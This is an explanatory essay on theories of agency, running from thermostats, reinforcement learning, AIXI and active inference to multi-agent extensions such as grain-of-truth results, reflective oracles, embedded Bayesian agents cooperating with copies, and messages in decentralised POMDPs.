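# From single agents to collective agents: how theories of agency extend to shared environments and to groups

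## What does a theory of a single agent say, and what does it take for granted?

An agent, in the sense common to biology, economics and computer science, is a system that one can usefully describe as pursuing a goal in response to what it senses. A theory of agency makes this description precise by specifying what the system senses and does, what it means to have a goal, and which systems are not agents. Most such theories describe one agent in one environment. But real environments usually contain other agents, and many agents are made up of smaller ones, as companies are of employees and animals are of cells. Whether single-agent theories extend to these cases depends on what the theories already include.

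### The loop of action and observation

A living-room thermostat is set to 20°C. Its sensor reads 18, so it switches on the furnace. The furnace warms the room, which raises the next reading, and once the reading passes 20, the thermostat switches the furnace off.

The reading is an *observation* and the switching is an *action*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps the history of observations and actions to the next action; this thermostat's policy uses only the latest reading. The *environment* is everything that receives the actions and produces the observations, which here includes the furnace, the walls, the weather, and anyone who opens the window. The thermostat's actions affect its later readings, which determine its later actions, so the thermostat and its environment form a *feedback loop*.

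### Four families of theory

Feedback control is the family closest to the thermostat. Here an agent is a system that holds a sensed variable near a *reference value* (20°C) despite disturbances. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tied purpose to this mechanism: the distance from the goal steers the behaviour, and the steering reduces the distance, which is negative feedback. A clock moves in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, so they denied it purpose. A target-seeking torpedo has one. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop as two equations that hold at the same time:

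$$q = O\,(r - p), \qquad p = I\,(F q + d)$$

Here *r* is the reference value, *p* the sensed value, *q* the output and *d* the disturbance, while *O*, *I* and *F* are constants for the strength of each link. Setting *I* and *F* to 1 and solving gives *p* = (*Or* + *d*)/(1 + *O*). Suppose a heater's output rises in proportion to the error, with *O* = 50, in a room that would settle at 10°C unheated. With the heater on, the room settles at 19.8°C. If a cold snap lowers the unheated temperature to 0°C, the room settles at 19.6°C, only 0.2°C lower, even though the thermostat doesn't measure the weather.

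A larger *O* would reduce the error further, but only up to a point, because a loop that corrects too strongly can overshoot. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, and swings wider with each correction until it misses the light altogether. Marken therefore requires stronger loops to respond more slowly. He counts the thermostat as a control system without reservation, and it passes a test he borrows from William James, which is whether a system changes what it does to reach the same end when something gets in the way. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at a card placed in between, whereas Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. The thermostat passes because it runs the furnace longer when a window is open.

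Reinforcement learning and much of economics start from a score instead of a reference value. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

where *γ*, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 10. Keeping the total finite matters more than it may seem: *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) shows, on assumptions of which one is by its own account perhaps implausible, that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

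The ideal case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that does not know which environment it is in. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and weights each by 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it (*Quantum AIXI*, 2025). An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. Each new observation shifts the weights towards the environments that predicted it, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward under that weighting, although others can beat it in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a benchmark.

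Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) requires an agent, an environment and a goal, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that the agent's inner workings do not matter so long as it produces output and receives input that includes a reward. A thermostat has a policy, which an observer can score by its average error, but it receives no reward and its policy never improves, so it is hardly a maximiser. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions came to have different consequences. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if the heater's effect changed. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count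 as an agent. The same reasoning excludes most policies produced by reinforcement learning, once training stops and the policy is fixed.

Active inference comes from neuroscience, chiefly from Karl Friston. An agent in this theory has a *generative model*, a probability model *p*(*o*, *s*) of how hidden causes *s* produce observations *o*, along with current beliefs *q*(*s*) about those causes. It perceives and acts so as to lower one quantity, variational free energy:

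$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\,\right] - \ln p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the beliefs lie from the ones that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so *F* cannot fall below −ln *p*(*o*), which is the surprise of the observation under the model. The agent can lower *F* by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting so that less surprising observations arrive. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, used the example of a cup of tea to explain the idea to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. If a brain predicts a cup in the hand but the hand is empty, the error goes away when the brain drops the prediction or the hand picks up the cup. "Fixed priors" keep an animal from always dropping the prediction. For example, no amount of cold will revise its expectation of a normal body temperature.

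The theory also defines the agent's boundary, using a *Markov blanket*: a set of variables that, once known, makes the system's inside statistically independent of its outside. For the thermostat, the natural candidates are the sensor reading and the switch position. An agent is then a system with such a blanket whose inner states and actions keep free energy low. By this broad definition, a thermostat is an agent, with 20°C as its fixed prior and an almost empty generative model. Kulveit regards predictive perception as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, the extension to action as contested, and the ambition to cover all living things as possibly too bold. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, objects that the formalism is hard to apply to any but the simplest agents.

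Behavioural theories ignore a system's internal mechanism. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the work of Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires one attributes to it. The last is the *intentional stance*, and a system counts as an agent when taking that stance is useful. The stance predicts a thermostat well ("it is trying to keep the room at 20"), but so does the wiring diagram, so a thermostat is an agent only in a weak sense.

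The behavioural approach makes it too easy to attribute goals. One can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. In inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to recover goals from behaviour, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, as Abel and colleagues point out. Some further principle has to determine which of the goals that fit a system's behaviour are worth attributing to it, and Dennett's is predictive usefulness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects instead that the behavioural approach overlooks a system's internal capacities. On this view, a brain keeps its agency even when the body cannot carry out the intended movement. Regulating a room does not make a thermostat an agent, because it has no inner means of weighing alternatives.

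Theories disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, mostly because they set different minimum requirements for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that Russell and Norvig's classification includes it at the lowest level, as a "simple reflex agent". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum because it has a setpoint and does little more than compare the temperature with it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) prefers a scale, on which the thermostat's actions are reactive and it has no model of outcomes. The choice matters for groups because a minimum low enough to include a thermostat will also include many groups, while a high one will exclude groups that people ordinarily credit with goals.

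### Three assumptions

The standard picture divides the world into one agent and its environment, which is everything else. It assumes that the boundary between the two is given, that the environment does not learn, and that the environment does not model the agent. These assumptions cause no problems when the agent is a thermostat in an empty house.

Even with a thermostat, the agent's boundary is less clear than it looks, because the dial setting could belong to the thermostat or to the person who turned the dial. Control theorists have disagreed over the same question. Marken places the reference signal, which corresponds to the dial setting, inside the organism. The manual-control tradition, which grew out of studies of pilots and other operators after the Second World War, uses the same control theory but places the signal outside, in the task. As a result, Marken looks for the variables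 that an organism controls, while the manual-control tradition measures how the organism converts stimulus into response. Abel and colleagues describe a similar choice in machine learning, where one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers, and even basic quantities such as the optimal policy change with the choice. Active inference handles the problem better than the other families of theory because a Markov blanket supplies a criterion for the boundary, though somebody still has to choose the variables. Swarup adds the practical worry that, because people do part of their thinking with computers, anyone who can tamper with the computer can also tamper with the thinking.

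The assumption about learning is clearest in the setup of *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, where a fixed policy and the environment together determine everything that happens. The weather varies without learning anything from a thermostat, but a housemate may learn from it. If she notices that the heating comes on at six and starts opening the window at five to six, tomorrow's readings depend on what she learned today. Swarup gives the example of the stock market, where traders exploit a profitable regularity, prices adjust, and the regularity disappears. The mathematics allows for this, because an environment may respond to the entire history and so may contain a learner, and AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment of that kind. Other learners cause problems for methods that estimate the environment's responses from past data and assume those responses won't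 change, which include many of the methods people use in practice.

An environment can learn by trial and error without modelling the agent, so the assumption that it does not model the agent is separate from any assumption about whether it learns. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe a cat that runs towards the place where a mouse is going to be. This works as long as the mouse's path does not depend on the cat's forecast. If the mouse anticipates the cat, the cat has to predict what the mouse expects it to do. AIXI faces a related problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a computer could at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so a world containing a second AIXI is not guaranteed to be among them.

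### Sideways and upwards

We can extend single-agent theory in two ways. We can leave the agent unchanged and add other agents to its environment, or we can work out when several agents together form one agent with its own observations, actions and goal.

The mathematics of relations between agents at the same level is mature. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group observed when it announced its programme that almost all of game theory concerns such relations, and that nothing comparably good describes how a composite agent relates to its parts. Social choice theory studies voting and similar procedures for combining individual preferences into a collective one. It has no natural way to express a collective's influence on its members, as when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal.

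Describing every member of a group and all their interactions does not by itself give a theory of the group's agency. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit suggests applying Dennett's test to the group as well as to its members. A reader's reply to him contains a small model in which the group and its members can get different results. In this model, a decision counts as intentional if it is the single best option available under some belief and some utility function.

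Two people play matching pennies, and each may show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin. Suppose each believes that the other will counter any definite choice. Showing heads or tails then loses, while tossing wins half the time, so tossing is the single best option for each player and each has intent. If we treat the pair as one decision-maker, the two tosses give four outcomes, each with a probability of one quarter. The average value of the four outcomes cannot exceed the highest, so the pair would do at least as well by choosing the outcome with the highest value. No utility function therefore makes the double toss the single best joint decision, and the pair has no intent. If both players had shown heads, a utility function that assigns the highest value to two heads would have made their joint choice the best one, and the pair would have had intent along with its members.

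## What changes when the environment contains other agents that are modelling you?

The sideways extension adds other agents to the environment. The loop of action and observation stays the same, but the environment becomes harder to predict because the other agents learn from the original agent and may be trying to predict it.

### One game, several environments

Suppose several agents act at the same time. Each chooses an action from its own history, the joint environment receives all the actions together, and each agent then gets an observation and a reward of its own. The observation may reveal what the others did, or include messages from them. For any one agent, everything that happens between its action and its next observation is a single process, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call its *personal environment*. With two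 agents, the personal environment of agent 1 is

$$\nu^1(e^1 \mid h^1, a^1) = \sum_{h^2} P(h^2 \mid h^1) \sum_{a^2} \pi^2(a^2 \mid h^2)\; \mu(e^1 \mid h^1, h^2, a^1, a^2)$$

Here *h*¹ and *h*² are the two agents' histories, *a*¹ and *a*² their actions, *e*¹ is what agent 1 receives next (reward included), *μ* is the joint environment and *π*² is agent 2's policy. The function averages over everything agent 2 may have seen, using *π*² for what agent 2 would do in each case and *μ* for the result of both actions. It therefore depends on agent 2's policy but, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes, not on agent 1's.

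The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large the effect can be. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The game repeats forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. One possible opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other player's last move. Another always defects.

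Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Against a constant defector, always defecting earns more than always cooperating.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
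| Constant defector | 0 | 10 |

The rules and payoffs are the same in both rows. Only the personal environment differs, and with it the better policy.

An agent that doesn't know which opponent it faces can weigh the two personal environments by their probabilities, as AIXI does with every computable environment. The opponent's first move reveals which one it is, so only the agent's own first move is hard to choose. Cooperating first and then adapting is worth 30 against tit-for-tat and 9 against the defector. Defecting first and then adapting is worth 29.3 and 10, because tit-for-tat retaliates for only one round. The agent should therefore cooperate first if it gives tit-for-tat a probability above 10/17 (about 59%). This is an ordinary single-agent calculation, and it works because both opponents follow fixed rules that are already among the agent's hypotheses.

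### Partners that learn

Learning partners break the assumption of *stationarity*, which is that the same action in the same situation will go on having the same consequences.

Suppose two learners that judge each action by its past rewards have settled into cooperation, which earns each of them 3 per round. One tries defecting for a few rounds, earns 5 each time and concludes that defecting is better. The other now earns 0 by cooperating, so it switches to defecting too, and both end up with 1. The first learner's estimate was correct while its partner was cooperating, but the partner had stopped by the time the learner acted on the estimate.

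Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of learning retrospective, and argue that an agent among other learners must instead improve its policy against a predicted future. This prediction is possible in principle because an environment that responds to the whole history can contain a learner. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict its partner without assuming stationarity if its hypotheses include the partner's learning rule. Some existing algorithms already estimate how an agent's actions will shape its partner's learning, but they often assume that the partner isn't doing the same. That assumption is false when two copies of such an algorithm interact.

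### Where the nesting stops

In William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, Vizzini has to work out which of two cups his opponent Westley has poisoned. He reasons about what Westley would expect him to think, then about what Westley would expect him to conclude from that, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the scene is a game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ.

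One way to stop the regress is to cut it off at a chosen depth. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi did this in 2005 with the *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of planning for an agent that can't see the state of the world and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi enlarged the state to include a model of what the other agent believes, what it wants and how it decides. The other agent may also hold a model of the first, so the beliefs nest until they reach the chosen depth. A level-0 agent treats the others as noise in its surroundings. A level-1 agent plans against level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent plans against agents at level 1 or below.

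Matching pennies shows what goes wrong. Suppose a level-0 player always shows heads, and each higher level responds to the level just below it. At level 1, the player who wants a match shows heads and the player who wants a mismatch shows tails. At level 2, both show tails. If two level-2 players meet, the one who wants a mismatch expects heads from the other, gets tails and loses. At level 3 that player switches to heads, so the opponent predicts wrongly instead, and higher levels repeat the cycle.

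The cut-off removes every hypothesis in which the partner reasons as deeply as the agent does. So an agent at level *k* can learn a good deal about shallower partners, but it can't learn the truth about an equally deep one, however much evidence it gets. Greater depth also takes more computation, because at each level the agent has to solve its partner's planning problem to solve its own.

### A grain of truth

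The alternative is to look for a set of hypotheses rich enough to include the agents who hold them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what would follow from having such a set, for players in an infinitely repeated game who see all past moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with beliefs about how the others play, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Suppose each player's beliefs also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive prior probability, however small, to the way the others in fact play. After a finite time, the players' behaviour will then closely resemble an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching policy while the others keep theirs. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

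The grain of truth matters because it limits how wrong a Bayesian can be. If the truth has prior probability *w*, the total prediction error over all time is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. A player who gives an opponent's true policy a prior of 1/1,024 will therefore make at most 10 bits of error in predicting it, even if the game never ends. Once the predictions are nearly right, a best response to the predictions is nearly a best response to the other players.

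In a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each believe that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the possible switching rounds, its best response is another policy of the same kind. For example, if it comes to expect a defection in round 10, its best policy is to cooperate until round 9 and defect from then on.

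Larger sets of hypotheses usually lack this property. Meulemans and colleagues describe what happens when we try to repair them. Agent 1's best policy is not among agent 2's hypotheses, so we add it. This changes agent 2's beliefs, and its best policy becomes one that agent 1 hasn't considered. Adding that policy to agent 1's hypotheses changes agent 1's beliefs and therefore its best policy, so the policy we added to agent 2's hypotheses is out of date. We need a fixed point, a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the set. Including every possible policy doesn't help, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

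John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many games no set of policies can meet four conditions together, which Wyeth and colleagues restate as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set stays closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.
- For every randomising policy in the set, there is a deterministic one, also in the set, that always picks an action to which the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability.

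The theorem covers games like matching pennies, where no action is safe, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better move in any single round. It therefore doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's example. Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified another obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player tosses a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Small random changes to the payoffs make the probability of an exact tie zero, so rational players won't randomise. But a player who doesn't randomise can be exploited by anyone who has learned to predict it.

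### Reflective oracles

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first non-trivial set of policies with a grain of truth came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper. The solution uses an *oracle*, which in computability theory is a black box that a program can query. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective* oracles in 2015. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program, which may itself use the same oracle, produces a given output with a probability above *p*. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may return either answer at random.

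Allowing the oracle to answer randomly in that last case removes the paradox. A program might ask the oracle whether it will show heads with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of what it hears. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always show tails, and the answer would be false. A constant no would also be false, because the program would always show heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with a probability of exactly one half, which is the one case in which a random answer is allowed.

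*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied this to players in a game. A player's beliefs about its opponent can be a weighted mixture of all the policies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out, and the mixture can itself be such a program. To find the best response to it, the player has to compare the values of its actions, *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*), which lie between 0 and 1. It can do so by describing a program that outputs *a* with probability ½(*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) + 1) and asking the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. The best response is therefore also a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of the policies in the mixture.

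Wyeth and colleagues draw two main results from this construction. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who hold such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and so converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had suggested this without fully proving it. In matching pennies with heavily discounted future rewards, both players end up choosing heads or tails with close to equal probability, although Bayesian decision-making does not require them to randomise.

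In the other result, the players need not know the game, or even that other players exist. A purely Bayesian player may never explore enough to find out, so the proof uses *Thompson sampling*. Each player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. When the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

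Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set fails his last condition. One of its policies queries the oracle at step *t* about what the *t*-th program on the list would do, then does something else, so no deterministic policy on the list can match it at every step. Foster and Young's argument doesn't rule it out either, because it needs payoffs disturbed by arbitrary real numbers, while the players here consider only countably many possibilities. Some reflective oracles are also *limit-computable*, which means an ordinary program can produce successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

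The weak point is the requirement that all players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this for players in general, but suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. An agent can do without the shared oracle if its opponents follow computable policies, since those are also in the set. But two players who fully reason about each other must break ties in compatible ways, which the shared oracle guarantees.

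### Agents that predict themselves

The players described so far have beliefs about the other players but treat their own policy as outside the world, which is awkward when the others are forming beliefs about that policy. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own model of the world. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has hypotheses about *universes*, each of which is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. A universe thus describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. The weighted mixture of universes, *ρ*, predicts both the agent's own next action, *ρ*(*a* | *h*), and what it will observe after taking that action, *ρ*(*e* | *h*, *a*).

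The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on its observations. When it takes action *a*, the weight of each universe *λ* changes to

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Suppose an agent is about to play one round against a partner and considers two universes equally likely. In the first, both players are cooperative types who each cooperate with 90% probability, independently of the other. In the second, both are uncooperative types who each cooperate with 10% probability, again independently. Before acting, the agent expects its partner to cooperate with 50% probability. If the agent cooperates, its probability of being in the first universe rises to 90%, and the partner's probability of cooperating rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the agent defects, the partner's probability of cooperating falls to 18%. The two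 choices are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, since neither player's choice influences the other's in either universe.

Meulemans and colleagues call such a connection *functional similarity*. Its usual sources are a shared origin, as with two AI systems built on the same base model or two organisms with common genes, and similar solutions to similar problems. They measure it by comparing the prior probability of a policy and an environment together with the product of their separate probabilities:

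$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If there are four equally likely policies and the agent is certain that its partner has the same policy, then *S* = log₂(¼ ÷ ¹⁄₁₆) = 2 bits. The upper limit on total prediction error falls by the same amount, from 4 bits to 2. The actual error may not fall in a particular universe, but averaged over the prior, an agent that allows for similarity never predicts worse than one that treats itself and its environment as unrelated. If *S* = 0 everywhere, an embedded agent that plans optimally behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian one.

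The prior must therefore assign a probability to the agents being similar. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because the same program can describe both. They prove that a *Solomonoff prior*, which weights hypotheses by simplicity as AIXI does, always connects the agent's policy with its environment to some degree.

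An embedded agent also needs a grain of truth about itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent that applies a Solomonoff prior directly to its combined sequence of actions and observations. They tested the prior on one of the simplest possible environments, which returns the agent's last action as its reward. For some action sequences, the predictions never settle on this rule. No computer could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one, but they cannot rule it out because the agent's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. The predictor does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

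To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult them, to universes. They also offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. It is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself, and the copy matches its choice with probability *q*. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If the copy always matches, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. In the example with two universes, *q* is 0.82, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting is worth 1.72.

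This way of choosing is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about. The causal theorist objects that the copy makes its own choice, which the agent can't alter. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. In the example with two universes, *p* is one half, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. The causal theorist can agree that cooperating is good news, because it means the copy probably cooperated too, but doesn't count this as a reason to cooperate.

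Meulemans and colleagues accept that there is no causal link, and in repeated games they build every universe so that simultaneous moves can't influence each other. They reply that the causal calculation updates the agent's beliefs on what the agent sees but not on what it does, and so leaves out what the agent's own deliberation reveals about others who deliberate in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the others' policies would stay the same if the agent's were different, which may be false when the policies have a common source. They also give two practical reasons for evidential reasoning: it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities, not the effects of interventions.

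The practical reasons don't answer the objection, because the causal theorist disputes how to act on the prediction, not the prediction itself. The point about the others' policies is stronger. If two agents run the same deterministic program on the same input, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, yet the causal calculation gives weight to that case. With a copy that matches only 82% of the time, however, such cases do occur, and the causal theorist can insist that in every one of them the agent would have done better by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues can prove how agents behave once they reason evidentially, but the dispute over what is rational remains open.

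### What embedded agents converge to

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs agree with what happens. They may still be wrong about the results of actions the agent never takes. Mutual cooperation between twins is such an equilibrium if each believes the other will match its choice, since both cooperate and neither sees anything to contradict that belief.

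In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents know each other's policies and share one probability distribution that describes how those policies depend on one another. An agent uses this distribution to predict what the others would do if it took an action it never takes. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the others' policies would stay fixed. Mutual cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium if twins always match under the shared distribution, but it is never a Nash equilibrium.

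The convergence theorems need a grain of truth and also a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning the agent gives positive probability to every possible finite history. Without a grain of uncertainty, the agent couldn't predict what would follow an action it was certain not to take.

| Agents and setting | Conditions | What they approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian agents, repeated game with all moves visible | Grain of truth | Nash equilibrium |
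| Embedded agents, same game | Grain of truth and of uncertainty | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Embedded agents with identical beliefs, same game | Grain of truth and of uncertainty | Embedded equilibrium |
| Embedded agents, any environment, private observations | Grain of truth and of uncertainty | Subjective correlated embedded equilibrium, in which each agent also relies on its private history |

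Meulemans and colleagues show how cooperation can emerge over time between two identical agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is zero, so the agents give no weight to future rewards or retaliation and neither can motivate them to cooperate. Each agent gives a prior probability *α* to its partner being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the partner's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks that, given its own cooperation, the partner is more likely to be a copy than not. Both agents begin by defecting, and each round in which their moves match is further evidence that they are copies.

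Suppose that a policy drawn from the prior would defect *k* times in a row with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95/2*ᵏ*. If *α*, the prior probability that the agents are copies, is 10%, they defect for four rounds. By then the probability that they are copies, given that they cooperate next, has reached 50.4%, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. If *α* is below about 4.8%, they defect forever. Both outcomes are approximate subjective embedded equilibria, so whether the agents cooperate in the long run depends on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues think that Occam's razor favours a large *α*.

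The results are weaker outside repeated games with visible moves. An agent may believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any collection of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs, and the same is true of ordinary subjective equilibria. In this general setting, convergence to an equilibrium is therefore little evidence that the agents are doing well. The contrast between the two kinds of agent also blurs, because an ordinary agent can learn to cooperate with its twin by coming to believe, falsely, that its own move causes the other's. Nothing in its experience contradicts this belief.

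Most of the theorems also assume planning over an infinite future. The framework includes agents that plan only a few steps ahead and rely on self-prediction for the rest. As such an agent learns to predict its own planning, its effective horizon grows. The proof that it eventually plans optimally requires a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any set of hypotheses, and that fails for Solomonoff priors. Agents that deliberately lengthen their planning horizon over time avoid this problem. Computation is a limitation throughout. Wyeth and Hutter describe the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

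In all of these theorems, the agents remain distinct. Twins that cooperate still have separate policies, observations and rewards, and they do not combine their utilities into a common goal. Each cooperates because it expects to receive more for itself that way.

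## How can communication be treated as part of a shared environment?

Agents that share an environment can learn about each other by watching what the others do, but they can also send messages. Sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation, so the loop of action and observation already covers communication, and a theory of agency doesn't need to add a direct channel between agents.

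### Messages as changes to the world

One housemate goes out and leaves a note on the kitchen table, asking the other to turn the heating off. Writing the note is an action that changes the state of the table. The table keeps that state until the other housemate comes in and sees the note, and reading it is an observation. Her policy maps her observations to her next action, so she turns the heating off. The table serves as *shared state*, a variable in the environment that several agents can change and sense.

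Speech works the same way. The air is the shared state, but it holds the message for only a moment, and anyone within earshot can hear it. An email waits on a server where only the addressee can read it. These channels differ in properties of the environment: who can write to the variable, who can read it, how long it keeps its value and how often the value changes by accident.

Shared state can also connect agents who aren't trying to communicate. In Xia (2026), *Optimal Order of Multi-Agent and General Many-Body Systems*, traders respond to outside news and to the last change in price, and the next change is the wealth-weighted average of their decisions. Suppose there is no news and the price rises by 10%. A trader with 60% of the wealth responds with a buy decision half the size of the rise, and a trader with the other 40% responds with a sell decision a quarter of its size. The price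 then rises by a further 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2%. Each trader has influenced the other, though both have observed only the price.

### Adding messages to a decentralised POMDP

The usual formal model for a team is the *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) defined in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. It extends the single-agent POMDP described earlier to several agents. For two agents, it consists of:

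- a set of states *s*, with a starting state
- a set of actions for each agent, *a*₁ and *a*₂
- the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) of each next state
- the probability of each pair of observations, *o*₁ and *o*₂, given the actions and the new state
- one reward *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂), which both agents want to maximise
- a horizon, the number of steps they have.

Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to its next action. The two agents can agree on their policies beforehand, but each then has to act only on its own observations.

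The model has no component for messages. To add them, we let each agent *i* write a message *m*ᵢ along with its ordinary action, give the state a cell *c*ᵢ to hold it, and include that cell in the other agent's observation:

$$\tilde a_i = (a_i, m_i), \qquad \tilde s = (s, c_1, c_2), \qquad \tilde o_1 = (o_1, c_2), \qquad \tilde o_2 = (o_2, c_1)$$

$$\tilde P(\tilde s' \mid \tilde s, \tilde a_1, \tilde a_2) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\; W(c_1' \mid m_1)\; W(c_2' \mid m_2)$$

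Here *W*(*c* | *m*) is the probability that writing *m* leaves *c* in the cell. On a perfect channel *c* always equals *m*, but on a noisy one it sometimes differs. If sending messages carries a penalty, we subtract it from the reward. The result is another ordinary Dec-POMDP, with more states, actions and observations.

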